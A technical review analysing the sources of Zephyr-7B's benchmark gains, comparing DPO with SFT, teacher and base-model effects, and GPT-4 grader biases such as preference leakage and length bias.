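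Li also compared methods across model sizes and found that their ranking changed with size. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT (54.4%) beat DPO (49.1%). At 7 billion, DPO (83.9%) and SimPO (85.8%) beat SFT (76.4%), which barely improved on the untrained model. Formatting explains much of this reversal, because answers received credit only if they were laid out in the expected way. Based on the gaps Li reports between strict and lenient marking, SimPO and SFT would score nearly the same under lenient marking, at about 80.9% and 80.3%. The data also differed, with SFT using the correct worked solutions that come with GSM8K and the preference methods using pairs of the model's own answers.

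Choosing pairs more cleverly doesn't obviously help either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on their own newly generated answers. Picking the pairs expected to be most informative gave no consistent advantage over picking pairs at random, and took about 20 times as long. The choice of judge mattered more, and with a weak judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons with their original versions while losing more than 10 points of accuracy on standard tests.

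### The pairs mattered, DPO much less

Training on pairs almost certainly improved Zephyr as a chat model. Meng and colleagues found gains with all nine losses, and DPO also raised Llama 3 8B from 6.6 to 7.7 on MT-Bench with the same two datasets. Since the gain appeared with different losses and base models, it is unlikely to be a fluke of one run. The size of the advantage over imitation is less certain. The 0.81-point lead comes from a single imitation run that went badly, and neither Meng and colleagues nor Ivison and colleagues trained a model on UltraFeedback's chosen answers alone.

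Other training methods could have replaced DPO. Google researchers published SLiC-HF in May 2023, the same month as DPO. It also trains directly on stored preference pairs, without reinforcement learning, and it reached 7.4 on MT-Bench with Zephyr's data. If DPO had never appeared, the Zephyr team could have used SLiC-HF and reported about the same MT-Bench score, though its AlpacaEval 2 score would have been about 4 points lower. With more time and hardware, the team could have used PPO and probably done slightly better.

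*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, likewise calls the choice among DPO-like algorithms "far less important than the initial model and the data". The evidence supports that claim about the choice of algorithm, but it doesn't support skipping preference training. After SFT on UltraChat alone, Mistral 7B scored 6.64, below Llama-2-Chat-70B's 6.86, and the DPO stage raised it above Llama's score.

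## How much do a stronger teacher and a better base model add?

Zephyr's training first used GPT-4 at the DPO stage, so the gain at that stage may have come from the stronger teacher rather than from DPO. Archit Sharma and colleagues tested this most directly in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, where they kept the prompts fixed and varied the teacher.

### The same prompts with different teachers

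Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 answer about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT that already came with answers from GPT-3.5. They compared four kinds of training on base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. The numbers in the table are approximate.

| Training | Answers for SFT | Pairs for DPO, with GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with GPT-3.5 as teacher | 46,000 from GPT-3.5 | none |
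| SFT, then DPO, with GPT-3.5 as teacher | 4,600 from GPT-3.5 | 41,400 |
| SFT with GPT-4 as teacher | 46,000 from GPT-4 | none |
| SFT, then DPO, with GPT-4 as teacher | 4,600 from GPT-4 | 41,400 |

The experiments used only 10% of the prompts for SFT before DPO because more SFT made little difference. Llama 7B's score rose quickly at first as it trained on more of GPT-3.5's answers, but barely changed between 10% and 100% of the prompts.

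Each preference pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the student after SFT. Both answers usually come from the student, but Sharma and colleagues included the teacher's because doing so produced better models and they wanted to test DPO under favorable conditions. They also used GPT-4 both to judge the pairs and to grade the final models, with the same written instructions. The scores are AlpacaEval win rates.

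With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, DPO on GPT-4's judgments raised the win rate above that of SFT on GPT-3.5's answers for every base model, often by more than 10 points, though Llama 7B gained much less.

For every base model, SFT alone on GPT-4's answers matched or beat DPO trained on GPT-4's judgments. When GPT-4 was both teacher and judge, adding DPO after SFT helped little or not at all. The pattern was the same when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4 in every role.

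Plain SFT did surprisingly well, given that the test favored DPO. DPO trained the student on GPT-4's preferences, and AlpacaEval also used GPT-4 as the judge. SFT only trained the student to imitate GPT-4's typical responses, which may not be the ones GPT-4 would rate highest. In their abstract, Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains from the preference stage "virtually entirely" to using a weaker model as the SFT teacher than as the source of feedback. They are more cautious in their closing section, where they write that the gains of open models might be an artifact of this mismatch.

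In an appendix, the researchers repeat the GPT-3.5 experiment on Mistral 7B with PPO. DPO had added 14.43 points to the SFT model's win rate. The best of five PPO runs added 3.36 points, and the worst lost 0.9. They suspect that their limited computing budget held PPO back, and they trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Ivison and colleagues found PPO slightly better than DPO with fuller training, so PPO's small gain here is probably due more to the budget than to the algorithm.

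According to the same appendix, PPO's gain is "substantially less (≈ 20 points)" than the gain from SFT on GPT-4's answers. This could mean that GPT-4's answers added 20 points to the GPT-3.5 model's score, or 20 more than PPO did, about 23 in total. Elsewhere in the paper, Mistral 7B scores 71.1 after DPO. If that is the run that gained 14.43 points, the model started at about 57, and SFT on GPT-4's answers brought it to between 77 and 80. SFT would then clearly beat DPO on this base model, by 6 to 9 points, though the appendix's wording is too loose for a more exact estimate.

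### Did DPO get a fair test?

GPT-4 contributed different amounts to DPO and SFT, even though the prompts were the same. In the DPO runs with GPT-3.5 as teacher, GPT-4 supplied about 41,400 verdicts of at most one bit each, or 5 kilobytes in total. For SFT, it wrote 46,000 answers, which with their prompts came to as much as 24 million tokens of training text. The experiment therefore compares two ways of distilling GPT-4, through its answers and through its judgments. The students learned at least as much from the answers. A gain of 14 points is impressive given how little information the verdicts contained.

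The comparison is still the right one for a team that can use GPT-4 either to write answers or to judge them. Sharma and colleagues point out that a verdict may cost more than an answer, since the judge has to read two answers first.

The preference pairs also limited what a model could learn from DPO. When GPT-3.5 was the teacher, every answer in the pairs came from GPT-3.5 or from a student trained on its answers. GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair but didn't write any of the answers. Zephyr's pairs came from 17 models, including GPT-4, so some of the answers in them were much better than those in its SFT data.

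The difficulty was different when GPT-4 was the teacher, because it must have preferred its own answer to a small student's in nearly every pair. Its verdicts therefore added almost no information beyond which model wrote each answer. Pan and colleagues proved that DPO is close to SFT on the chosen answers when those answers are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current student. Sharma's team sampled the student's answers only once, before DPO began, so the proof doesn't cover their case exactly. But it suggests that their last comparison was roughly between two losses for imitating GPT-4, which would explain why the results were similar.

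DPO might have added more with better pairs. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) paired answers from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral 7B Instruct to UltraFeedback's prompts, then labeled the same pairs in two ways. In one dataset, a reward model chose the winner of each pair, picking Gemma's answer about 70% of the time. In the other, they always marked the answer from Gemma, the stronger model, as chosen. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 chat model with DPO on each dataset. The model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 14.2 to 20.0 with the reward model's labels but fell to 10.3 with the fixed ones. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model changed less, but it also did worse with the fixed labels.

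Their explanation is that two answers from different models differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality. Gemma used more emojis, for example, and students trained on the fixed labels picked up its stylistic habits. To measure this, they divide the difference in quality by the total difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are a reward model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, $e$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other, and $p$ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Datasets with higher values tended to produce larger gains, with a correlation of 0.59. Pairs of the student's own answers had the highest or nearly the highest values, and pairs with fixed labels had the lowest.

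Sharma's pairs of GPT-4 and student answers resemble the fixed-label dataset because one source almost always won. But GPT-4's answers really were better than a small student's in most cases, whereas Gemma's lost about 30% of the time.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested a middle way. In each of three rounds, the student writes several answers to a prompt, and GPT-4o adds one of its own and rates them all, so the student's answer can win. A DPO-style update then trains the student on pairs with clearly different ratings. In a separate set of runs, removing GPT-4o's answers lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores by 6 to 10 points, as did keeping only the pairs that GPT-4o's answer won. A strong teacher's answers therefore seem to improve the pairs as long as the judge can also prefer the student's. These were single runs, and Tsai's team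 didn't train a student by SFT on GPT-4o's answers, so they can't say whether plain imitation would have done as well.

Some smaller choices by Sharma et al. may also have affected the outcome. They cut every training example to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, including the prompt. DPO made Tülu 2's answers 15% to 40% longer, and graders of the time tended to reward length, so the limit could have reduced DPO's usual gain. They also tried three learning rates for SFT but only one for DPO. Using the same model as judge and grader, however, should have helped DPO, as they intended. But GPT-4 was also both teacher and grader for the SFT models, which would have raised their scores if it tends to favor text like its own.

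Sharma's students also scored much lower than Zephyr. Zephyr's SFT model had the same base as Sharma's Mistral 7B student and learned from the same family of GPT-3.5 models, yet it scored 85.65 on AlpacaEval before any preference training. Sharma's student scored about 57 after SFT, 71.1 after DPO, and perhaps 80 after SFT on GPT-4's answers. Grading differences can explain some of this gap, but when the Tülu 2 team regraded the finished Zephyr with another version of GPT-4, its score fell by only four points. UltraChat's filtered dialogues had probably already taught Zephyr much of what Sharma's students learned only from GPT-4. We therefore can't assume that Zephyr would gain the same 14 points from DPO, or the same 20 or so from GPT-4's answers.

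### Why imitation helped here and hurt Zephyr

The Zephyr team's ablation seems to contradict these results. A second round of SFT on UltraFeedback's top-scoring answers lowered the model's scores, while DPO on pairs containing the same answers raised them.

The two imitation runs had very different teachers. Sharma's student models moved from GPT-3.5's answers to those of GPT-4, a stronger model. Zephyr's imitation run moved from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to the best of four from UltraFeedback's mixed pool, so much of its new data came from a worse teacher. These answers also varied in style, because 17 models wrote them under randomly assigned principles.

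DPO is less sensitive to the quality of the answers because it trains the student on the difference between two of them. If a student writes better than Vicuna, SFT on a Vicuna answer makes it worse. With DPO, the student can still learn from the same answer if it is paired with an even weaker one, for instance one that follows the instructions less closely.

SFT works on UltraFeedback's prompts once the answers are good enough, as it should if this explanation is right. Pan and colleagues started from the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 SFT model, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B. For about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected answers from the original dataset, a newer version of it and several Mistral models. A reward model then sorted five answers per prompt into tiers from best to worst. The table gives averages of three runs. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program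 can check, such as a word limit.

| Training on UltraFeedback prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 12.7 | 74.3 | 62.1 | 76.8 |
| More SFT, on the best answers | 35.8 | 74.1 | 61.6 | 79.5 |
| DPO, best answers against the student's current ones | 37.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best against worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 64.8 | 80.4 |
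| DPO, best against second-best | 33.6 | 76.0 | 62.5 | 79.0 |
| DPO, second-worst against worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 61.4 | 79.3 |

On AlpacaEval 2, SFT on the best answers nearly tripled the score and did about as well as DPO with the same chosen answers. The opposite happened to Zephyr, with many of the same prompts. SFT on good enough answers can therefore also produce a large part of DPO's gain in chat scores, which supports the teacher hypothesis outside Sharma's setup.

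DPO still beat SFT elsewhere, by 3.3 points on IFEval and 3.2 on MMLU, when the rejected answers were the worst ones. It had almost none of this advantage when the rejected answers were sampled from the student itself, as the theory predicts.

For Zephyr, these results suggest that SFT on answers from GPT-4 alone would have captured much of the gain from the DPO stage. How much is unknown, because neither Sharma's team nor Pan's used UltraChat or MT-Bench. GPT-4 would also have had to write some 200,000 dialogues, whereas the Zephyr team could download UltraFeedback with the judging already done.

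### The same DPO with different data

The last rows of the table all use DPO and differ only in the preference pairs. When the rejected answers were always the worst ones, improving the chosen answers from second-worst to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. The score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 when the chosen answers were always the best ones and only the rejected answers changed. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers the same and nearly halved the quality gap between them and the rejected answers, which lowered the score from 33.0 to 31.6.

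Ivison and colleagues had found almost the reverse in their smaller versions of UltraFeedback, where a student trained on GPT-4's answers did no better than one trained on Pythia's. But the two teams measured different things. Ivison's averages cover 11 benchmarks, most of them tests of knowledge, reasoning, programming or safety. In Pan's experiments, too, the quality of the chosen answers made little difference to GSM8K scores. It mattered most for AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark graded by an AI. Zephyr became famous for its scores on benchmarks of that kind, so Pan's results are probably the better guide to it.

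Even the worst data in Pan's table doubled the SFT model's chat score, from 12.7 to 25.8, though both answers in those pairs were poor compared with the rest of the pool. DPO can evidently improve a model substantially with mediocre answers and reliable judgments. The explanation of Zephyr's ablation depends on this.

The judge's instructions also affect how much DPO helps. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Tülu 3 model with plain DPO and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judge the answers under six different sets of instructions, keeping the prompts and the number of pairs the same. Before DPO, the model averaged 34.0 across five benchmarks. DPO raised the average to 43.5 when the judge scored one answer at a time, but to 40.3 when it compared two answers against a detailed list of criteria and explained its choice. The gain from DPO was therefore about 50% larger with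 the simpler instructions.

A model trained with better scoring, prompts and pairs averaged 5.3 points more than one trained on ordinary preference data. He et al. attribute 2.5 points of this gain to the choice of pairs, 1.8 to scoring and 1.1 to prompts. The best pairs had two good answers with a moderate gap in quality, and mixed the student's own answers with those of other models. The final dataset had only 14,000 pairs.

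A small part of UltraFeedback may be enough, too. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers to each prompt from a Llama 3.1 8B chat model and used a reward model to estimate the probability that each answer would beat each of the others. For some prompts, such as "Are you an AI assistant?", the answers are all about equally good, so the variance of these probabilities is close to zero. They prove that the size of DPO's update for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so the model can learn little from such prompts.

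They then trained the Llama model on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance. It scored 34.3 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 32.5 when trained on the full dataset and 24.8 before DPO. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, although the paper describes the labels in this experiment as human annotations. The advantage was smaller in their other tests. Mistral 7B scored 31.2 when trained on the half of UltraFeedback with the highest variance and 31.0 when trained on a random half.

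He and colleagues instead recommend prompts with low variance. They measure the spread in scores among answers from different models, while Guo's measure uses repeated answers from one model, so both could be right. But nobody has given a simple rule for which prompts are best, and Oh and colleagues found that clever ways of selecting pairs often did no better than random selection.

Djuhera and colleagues made the broadest comparison of ready-made datasets. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the same SFT, then trained each with identical DPO settings on five public preference datasets. They also assembled their own mixture, UltraMix. The scores are averages over 14 tests, none of which uses an AI grader.

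| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

UltraFeedback, the best of the 14 datasets in Ivison's 2024 comparison, ranked only in the middle here. It added 1.3 points for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen, while UltraMix added 6.0 and 5.5. The datasets differ in size as well as quality, and TuluDPO, with about 270,000 pairs, is several times as large as UltraFeedback. But UltraMix did better than TuluDPO despite being 30% smaller.

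To build UltraMix, Djuhera and colleagues had a Llama model rate every prompt in the five datasets and a reward model score both answers. They kept well-written prompts whose chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one and was good by the standards of its dataset, which left 170,000 pairs. Llama trained on these pairs scored only 0.2 points higher than Llama trained on TuluDPO. Adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and programming raised the lead to 1.4 points, and a further 3,000 on general questions and reasoning raised it to 2.1. A gain of 0.7 points from the last 3,000 pairs is hard to explain and may be partly luck.

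Which scores improve depends on what the dataset covers. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's HumanEval score from 57.9 to 70.7, more than any other dataset did, but lowered its score on a set of school science questions from 55.0 to 45.1.

With DPO held constant, the choice of data can change a chat score by 10 points or more, and a bad choice can leave the model worse than it was before. That supports the view that Zephyr's gains came more from its data than from its algorithm. It is less direct evidence for distillation from GPT-4, because the judge in He's experiments was an open Llama model, and Huang and Goyal's used no answers or verdicts from OpenAI.

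### How much did Mistral 7B contribute?

Djuhera's table also shows how much the base model matters. After SFT alone, Qwen scored 56.55, higher than Llama did with the best preference data. Both models were trained on the same SFT examples, so the 6.5-point gap comes from the base models.

The gap varied by benchmark. After SFT, Qwen was far ahead on MATH (36.2 against 12.1), MMLU (72.4 against 62.3) and HumanEval (72.7 against 57.9), but behind on GSM8K and IFEval. After DPO on UltraMix, Qwen kept its three large leads, roughly matched the other model on GSM8K (82.7 against 82.5) and came within about a point on IFEval. In a wider test of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, scores after SFT ranged from 33 to 57, and UltraMix raised each by between 2.5 and 6 points. Similarly, Gudibande and colleagues had found that when models were trained to imitate ChatGPT, a larger base model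 helped after more ChatGPT data had stopped helping.

The best evidence for 2023 models is an experiment by Sharma and colleagues, which tested whether Llama 7B had gained so little from DPO because its own answers made uninformative preference pairs. They trained Llama on pairs with Mistral 7B's answers and Mistral on pairs with Llama's. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates, with standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

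| Student | Pairs with Llama 7B's answers | Pairs with Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Training on pairs of Mistral's answers instead of Llama's added 2.6 points for either student, about the size of the error in such a comparison. Using Mistral instead of Llama as the student added 23.5 points with either set of pairs. Llama 7B's weaker results therefore came from the model itself rather than from the answers it supplied. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a base model's internal representations may limit how much it can learn from distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

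The 23.5 points overstate the difference in how well the two models learn from preferences, because they include any lead Mistral already had after SFT. The swap may also have changed less than it seems. If these pairs followed the main experiment's design, GPT-3.5 wrote one answer in each pair in both datasets, and only the other answer differed.

A stronger student doesn't always gain more from preference training. Tsai and colleagues ran their three rounds on two finished chat models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the original Mistral 7B Instruct. Llama's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 31.7 to 45.3 and Mistral's from 6.8 to 18.4. The gains were similar, and the 25-point gap between the models remained. By 2024, Mistral 7B was the weak model in such comparisons. Llama 7B may have been too weak to gain much from DPO, while every model in these later experiments was strong enough.

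Mistral 7B's advantage showed on MT-Bench even without DPO. Mistral AI's own chat version scored 6.84, almost the same as Llama-2-Chat-70B's 6.86. The near tie was due as much to MT-Bench and Llama-2-Chat as to Mistral 7B, because the larger model remained far ahead in knowledge and arithmetic.

The closest match to Zephyr on an older base model is the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2, which started from Llama 2. DPO widened Zephyr's lead over it on MT-Bench from about a third of a point to more than a full point, because Tülu 2's score didn't rise. That fits Sharma's finding that Mistral 7B gained more from preference training than Llama 7B did, although Zephyr and Tülu 2 also had different SFT data.

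On AlpacaEval, however, DPO brought the small Tülu 2 to 85.1, almost level with Zephyr's 86.3 from the same grader, even though Tülu 2 had an older base model. Zephyr's better base model can therefore explain much of its success on MT-Bench, but very little of its success on AlpacaEval.

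## Did the GPT-4 grader inflate the gains?

GPT-4 judged the preference data used to train Zephyr and also graded its benchmark answers, so some of the measured gains may reflect a closer fit to GPT-4's tastes rather than better quality. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 favors models distilled from it and "verbose, but potentially incorrect responses". Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* carries a similar caution.

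Both biases are real and may well explain why Zephyr outscored Llama-2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench, since human users slightly preferred Llama. They are less likely to explain the gain from the DPO stage.

### Graders favor their own students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a grader favors models trained on its own output. The title refers to a student model scoring too high because the grader is related to the model that produced the student's training data.

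GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Three copies of Mistral 7B were then trained with SFT, one on each teacher's answers, and so were three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The three teachers then graded the students against each other on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

The preference leakage score compares two graders because the students' true quality is unknown. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. The average of the two is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% higher than that in relative terms. Gemini preferred its own student in 63.2% of comparisons, which is 16.9% higher than that student's average. The score is the mean of these two excesses, 18.4%. Each grader moved the result about 9 percentage points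 toward its own student.

The table gives scores for the GPT-4o and Gemini students built on Mistral 7B, averaged over both benchmarks.

| How the grader is related to the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| It wrote the answers used for SFT | 23.6% |
| A model trained on its answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
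| It judged the pairs used for DPO | 5.2% |

To test DPO, Li and colleagues started with a model trained on human-written answers, sampled two of its answers to each prompt, and had GPT-4o or Gemini pick the better one. Training on these choices with DPO produced less than a quarter of the leakage that SFT on GPT-4o's or Gemini's own answers did.

Zephyr's leakage looks fairly mild by these measures. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from an older series than the GPT-4 grader, wrote Zephyr's SFT data, and GPT-4 contributed mainly judgments. But Zephyr's DPO pairs also included answers by GPT-4 and by models descended from ChatGPT, while the pairs in the DPO test contained only the student's own text. Leakage also barely shrank when it passed through an intermediate model. Zephyr's leakage was therefore probably somewhat larger than the DPO test's 5.2%.

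The measure can't detect a bias that both graders share, so the near-zero scores between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 (−0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for the Qwen ones) could mean that neither grader is biased or that both are biased in the same direction. Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 questions to find out which graders were biased. They found that Gemini favored its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. The scores in the table average GPT-4o's bias with Gemini's, so they may overstate the bias of OpenAI's models.

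The graders favored their own students' answers without recognizing them. Asked to pick its own student's answer from a pair, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But the answers did carry traces of their teachers, because a small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove these traces while keeping the meaning. Neutralizing the style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing the formatting cut it to 9.8%. The same surface features had misled crowd workers in the False Promise experiments. Leakage was smallest on math questions, where a grader can check the answer, and larger on writing and other open-ended tasks.

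### Does GPT-4 prefer its own writing?

A related bias is self-preference, which *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines as a model's tendency to favor its own outputs over those of people or other models, whether or not it recognizes them as its own.

Self-preference matters less for Zephyr because GPT-4 was grading another model's text. On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares every model's answers with its own, so self-preference would lower all the students' scores. It helps a student only if the student's writing resembles the grader's, which is preference leakage again.

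Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated the size of self-preference by having three models grade the same answers. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus gave it 28.2%. But Mistral Large also graded three other models an average of 7 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, compared with 13 points higher for itself, so only about 6 points look like self-preference. All three graders ranked the models in the same order. A bias of this size can change which of two similar models scores higher, but it won't make a weak model look strong.

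Some self-preference is also deserved, because the grader's own answer is sometimes better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates these cases from ones where the grader's answer is objectively worse, and finds that much of capable models' self-preference was deserved. But when capable models were wrong, they favored their own answers more strongly than weaker models did.

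### Longer answers win more often

A preference for longer answers is the easiest bias to exploit. In Dubois and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3% when they told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

Preference training tends to lengthen answers, as it did for Tülu 2. Zephyr's answers were even longer. Ivison and colleagues found that they averaged 2,721 characters on AlpacaEval, nearly twice as many as those of GPT-3.5-Turbo or the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after DPO. Since Tülu 2 had the same preference data and DPO settings, much of Zephyr's length must come from its SFT data or its base model. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter post from the time, suggests that longer answers explain many wins on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. According to the post, many people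 in the field already preferred the less wordy of two models with equal win rates.

People like long answers too. *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide to the benchmark by the software company Klu, lists how often various graders agree with the majority of human annotators. GPT-4 agreed 69.2% of the time, individual humans 65.7%, and a rule that always picks the longer answer 62.2%.

Part of the preference for length is reasonable, because a longer answer usually contains more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* by altering GPT-4's answers. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the original more often than it won, and so did answers padded with unrelated details. Answers with more relevant detail won. GPT-4 therefore doesn't reward length alone, and a correction that removes the whole effect of length may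 also remove credit for some real quality.

### What remains after correcting for length

Dubois and colleagues' correction, which AlpacaEval 2 adopted, models the probability that a model beats the reference answer to prompt $x$ as

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength against the reference model, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $\psi$ lets the effect of difficulty differ between models. The middle term depends on the difference in length between the model's answer $\ell_m$ and the reference answer $\ell_b$, divided by its standard deviation $s$. The tanh flattens out, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the formula to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities.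 The result estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was told to be concise or detailed. The rankings also changed considerably. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A DPO-trained Mistral model from the company Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places. Open models that had gone through preference training lost the most places, which suggests that some of them had been exploiting the bias.

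The correction works well only if each model gives both long and short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's answers are nearly all long, the formula can't reliably separate the effect of length from the model's strength, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

Most of DPO's gain remains after correcting for answer length. Hu and colleagues compared Tülu 2 with and without DPO, using reference answers about as long as the model's own. For the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO added 6.47 points under the ordinary method and 5.10 with matched lengths, so length accounts for about a fifth of the gain. When Meng and colleagues reran Zephyr's recipe, DPO added 6.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 with length control and 6.3 without it. They also graded MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo, which was much stricter than the original GPT-4 and gave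 the DPO model 5.9 instead of 7.3. DPO's gain was about the same under both graders, at 1.1 points with Turbo and 1.0 with the original. None of these checks rules out a bias that different versions of GPT-4 share.

Length bias tends to inflate the scores of DPO more than those of SFT on GPT-4's answers. SFT teaches a student to write at about GPT-4's length, while DPO can lead it to write answers longer than the chosen ones.

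### How a small bias could produce Zephyr's gain

Zephyr won 85.65% of its 805 AlpacaEval comparisons before the DPO stage and 90.60% after it, a difference of 40 comparisons. Its odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.6, from about 6 wins per loss to about 9.6.

A grader bias worth 9 points in an even match, like that of GPT-4o and Gemini toward their own SFT students, raises a model's win rate from 50% to 59% and multiplies its odds of winning by about 1.45. If the bias multiplied the odds by the same factor against any opponent, it would raise Zephyr's win rate before DPO from 85.65% to 89.6%. That is four of the five points Zephyr gained after DPO, with no improvement in quality. Asking a model for more detail can have the same effect. In Dubois and colleagues' test, it raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's uncorrected score from 9.2% to 12.8%, which also multiplies the odds by about 1.45.

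Leakage through judgments alone would inflate scores much less. On AlpacaEval 2, Li and colleagues' DPO students had a leakage score of 2.7%, which adds about 1.4 points in an even match. The same leakage would raise Zephyr's score from 85.65% to only 86.3%.

Zephyr's 0.48-point lead over Llama-2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench is just as fragile. The lead is an average over 160 answers, so it would vanish if GPT-4 gave Zephyr one point too many on about half of them.

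The same arithmetic weakens some of the evidence for distillation. In Archit Sharma and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 wrote the SFT answers, judged the preference pairs and graded the results, and SFT beat DPO by an estimated 6 to 9 points on Mistral 7B. SFT on a grader's answers causes more leakage than DPO on its judgments. The DPO model scored 71.1%. If the difference in leakage was as large for GPT-4 as in Li and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2 results, an SFT model that was no better would have scored about 77%. Leakage could therefore account for most of SFT's lead, though it wouldn't explain why DPO added so little when GPT-4 was already the teacher. This estimate is rough because Li and colleagues' results come from newer graders and a different version of AlpacaEval.

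### What people preferred

Chatbot Arena uses human votes instead of AI graders. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organizers turn the votes into ratings by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, the same model of comparisons that DPO uses. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time.

The table compares ratings from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update, with GPT-4's scores. The MT-Bench scores come from the Zephyr and Tülu 2 teams, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores come from Klu's copy of the leaderboard, which has no row for Zephyr.

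| Model | Human votes | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (June 2023) | 1112 | 8.39 | 14.1 | 22.7 |
| Tülu 2+DPO 70B | 1105 | 7.89 | 16.0 | 21.2 |
| Vicuna-33B | 1093 | 7.12 | 12.7 | 17.6 |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 1069 | 6.86 | 13.9 | 14.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | 1045 | 7.34 | – | – |

MT-Bench ranks the first four models in the same order as the voters and misplaces only Zephyr, which it puts above Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. The uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 scores reverse two neighboring pairs, and length control fixes both. Across 38 models, Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be chance ($p = 0.07$).

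By these ratings, Zephyr would lose to Llama-2-Chat-70B in about 53% of votes and to GPT-3.5-Turbo in about 60%. Zephyr and Llama-2-Chat-70B each had more than 8,000 votes, so the gap between them is unlikely to be chance. Using GPT-4 as the grader turned this narrow loss to Llama into a clear win. But the grader didn't make a weak model look strong, since winning 47% of the time against a model ten times its size is still impressive for a 7-billion-parameter model.

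Zephyr's rating was also 30 to 38 points lower than those of three other chat models built on Mistral 7B (Starling-7B, OpenChat-3.5 and OpenHermes-2.5).

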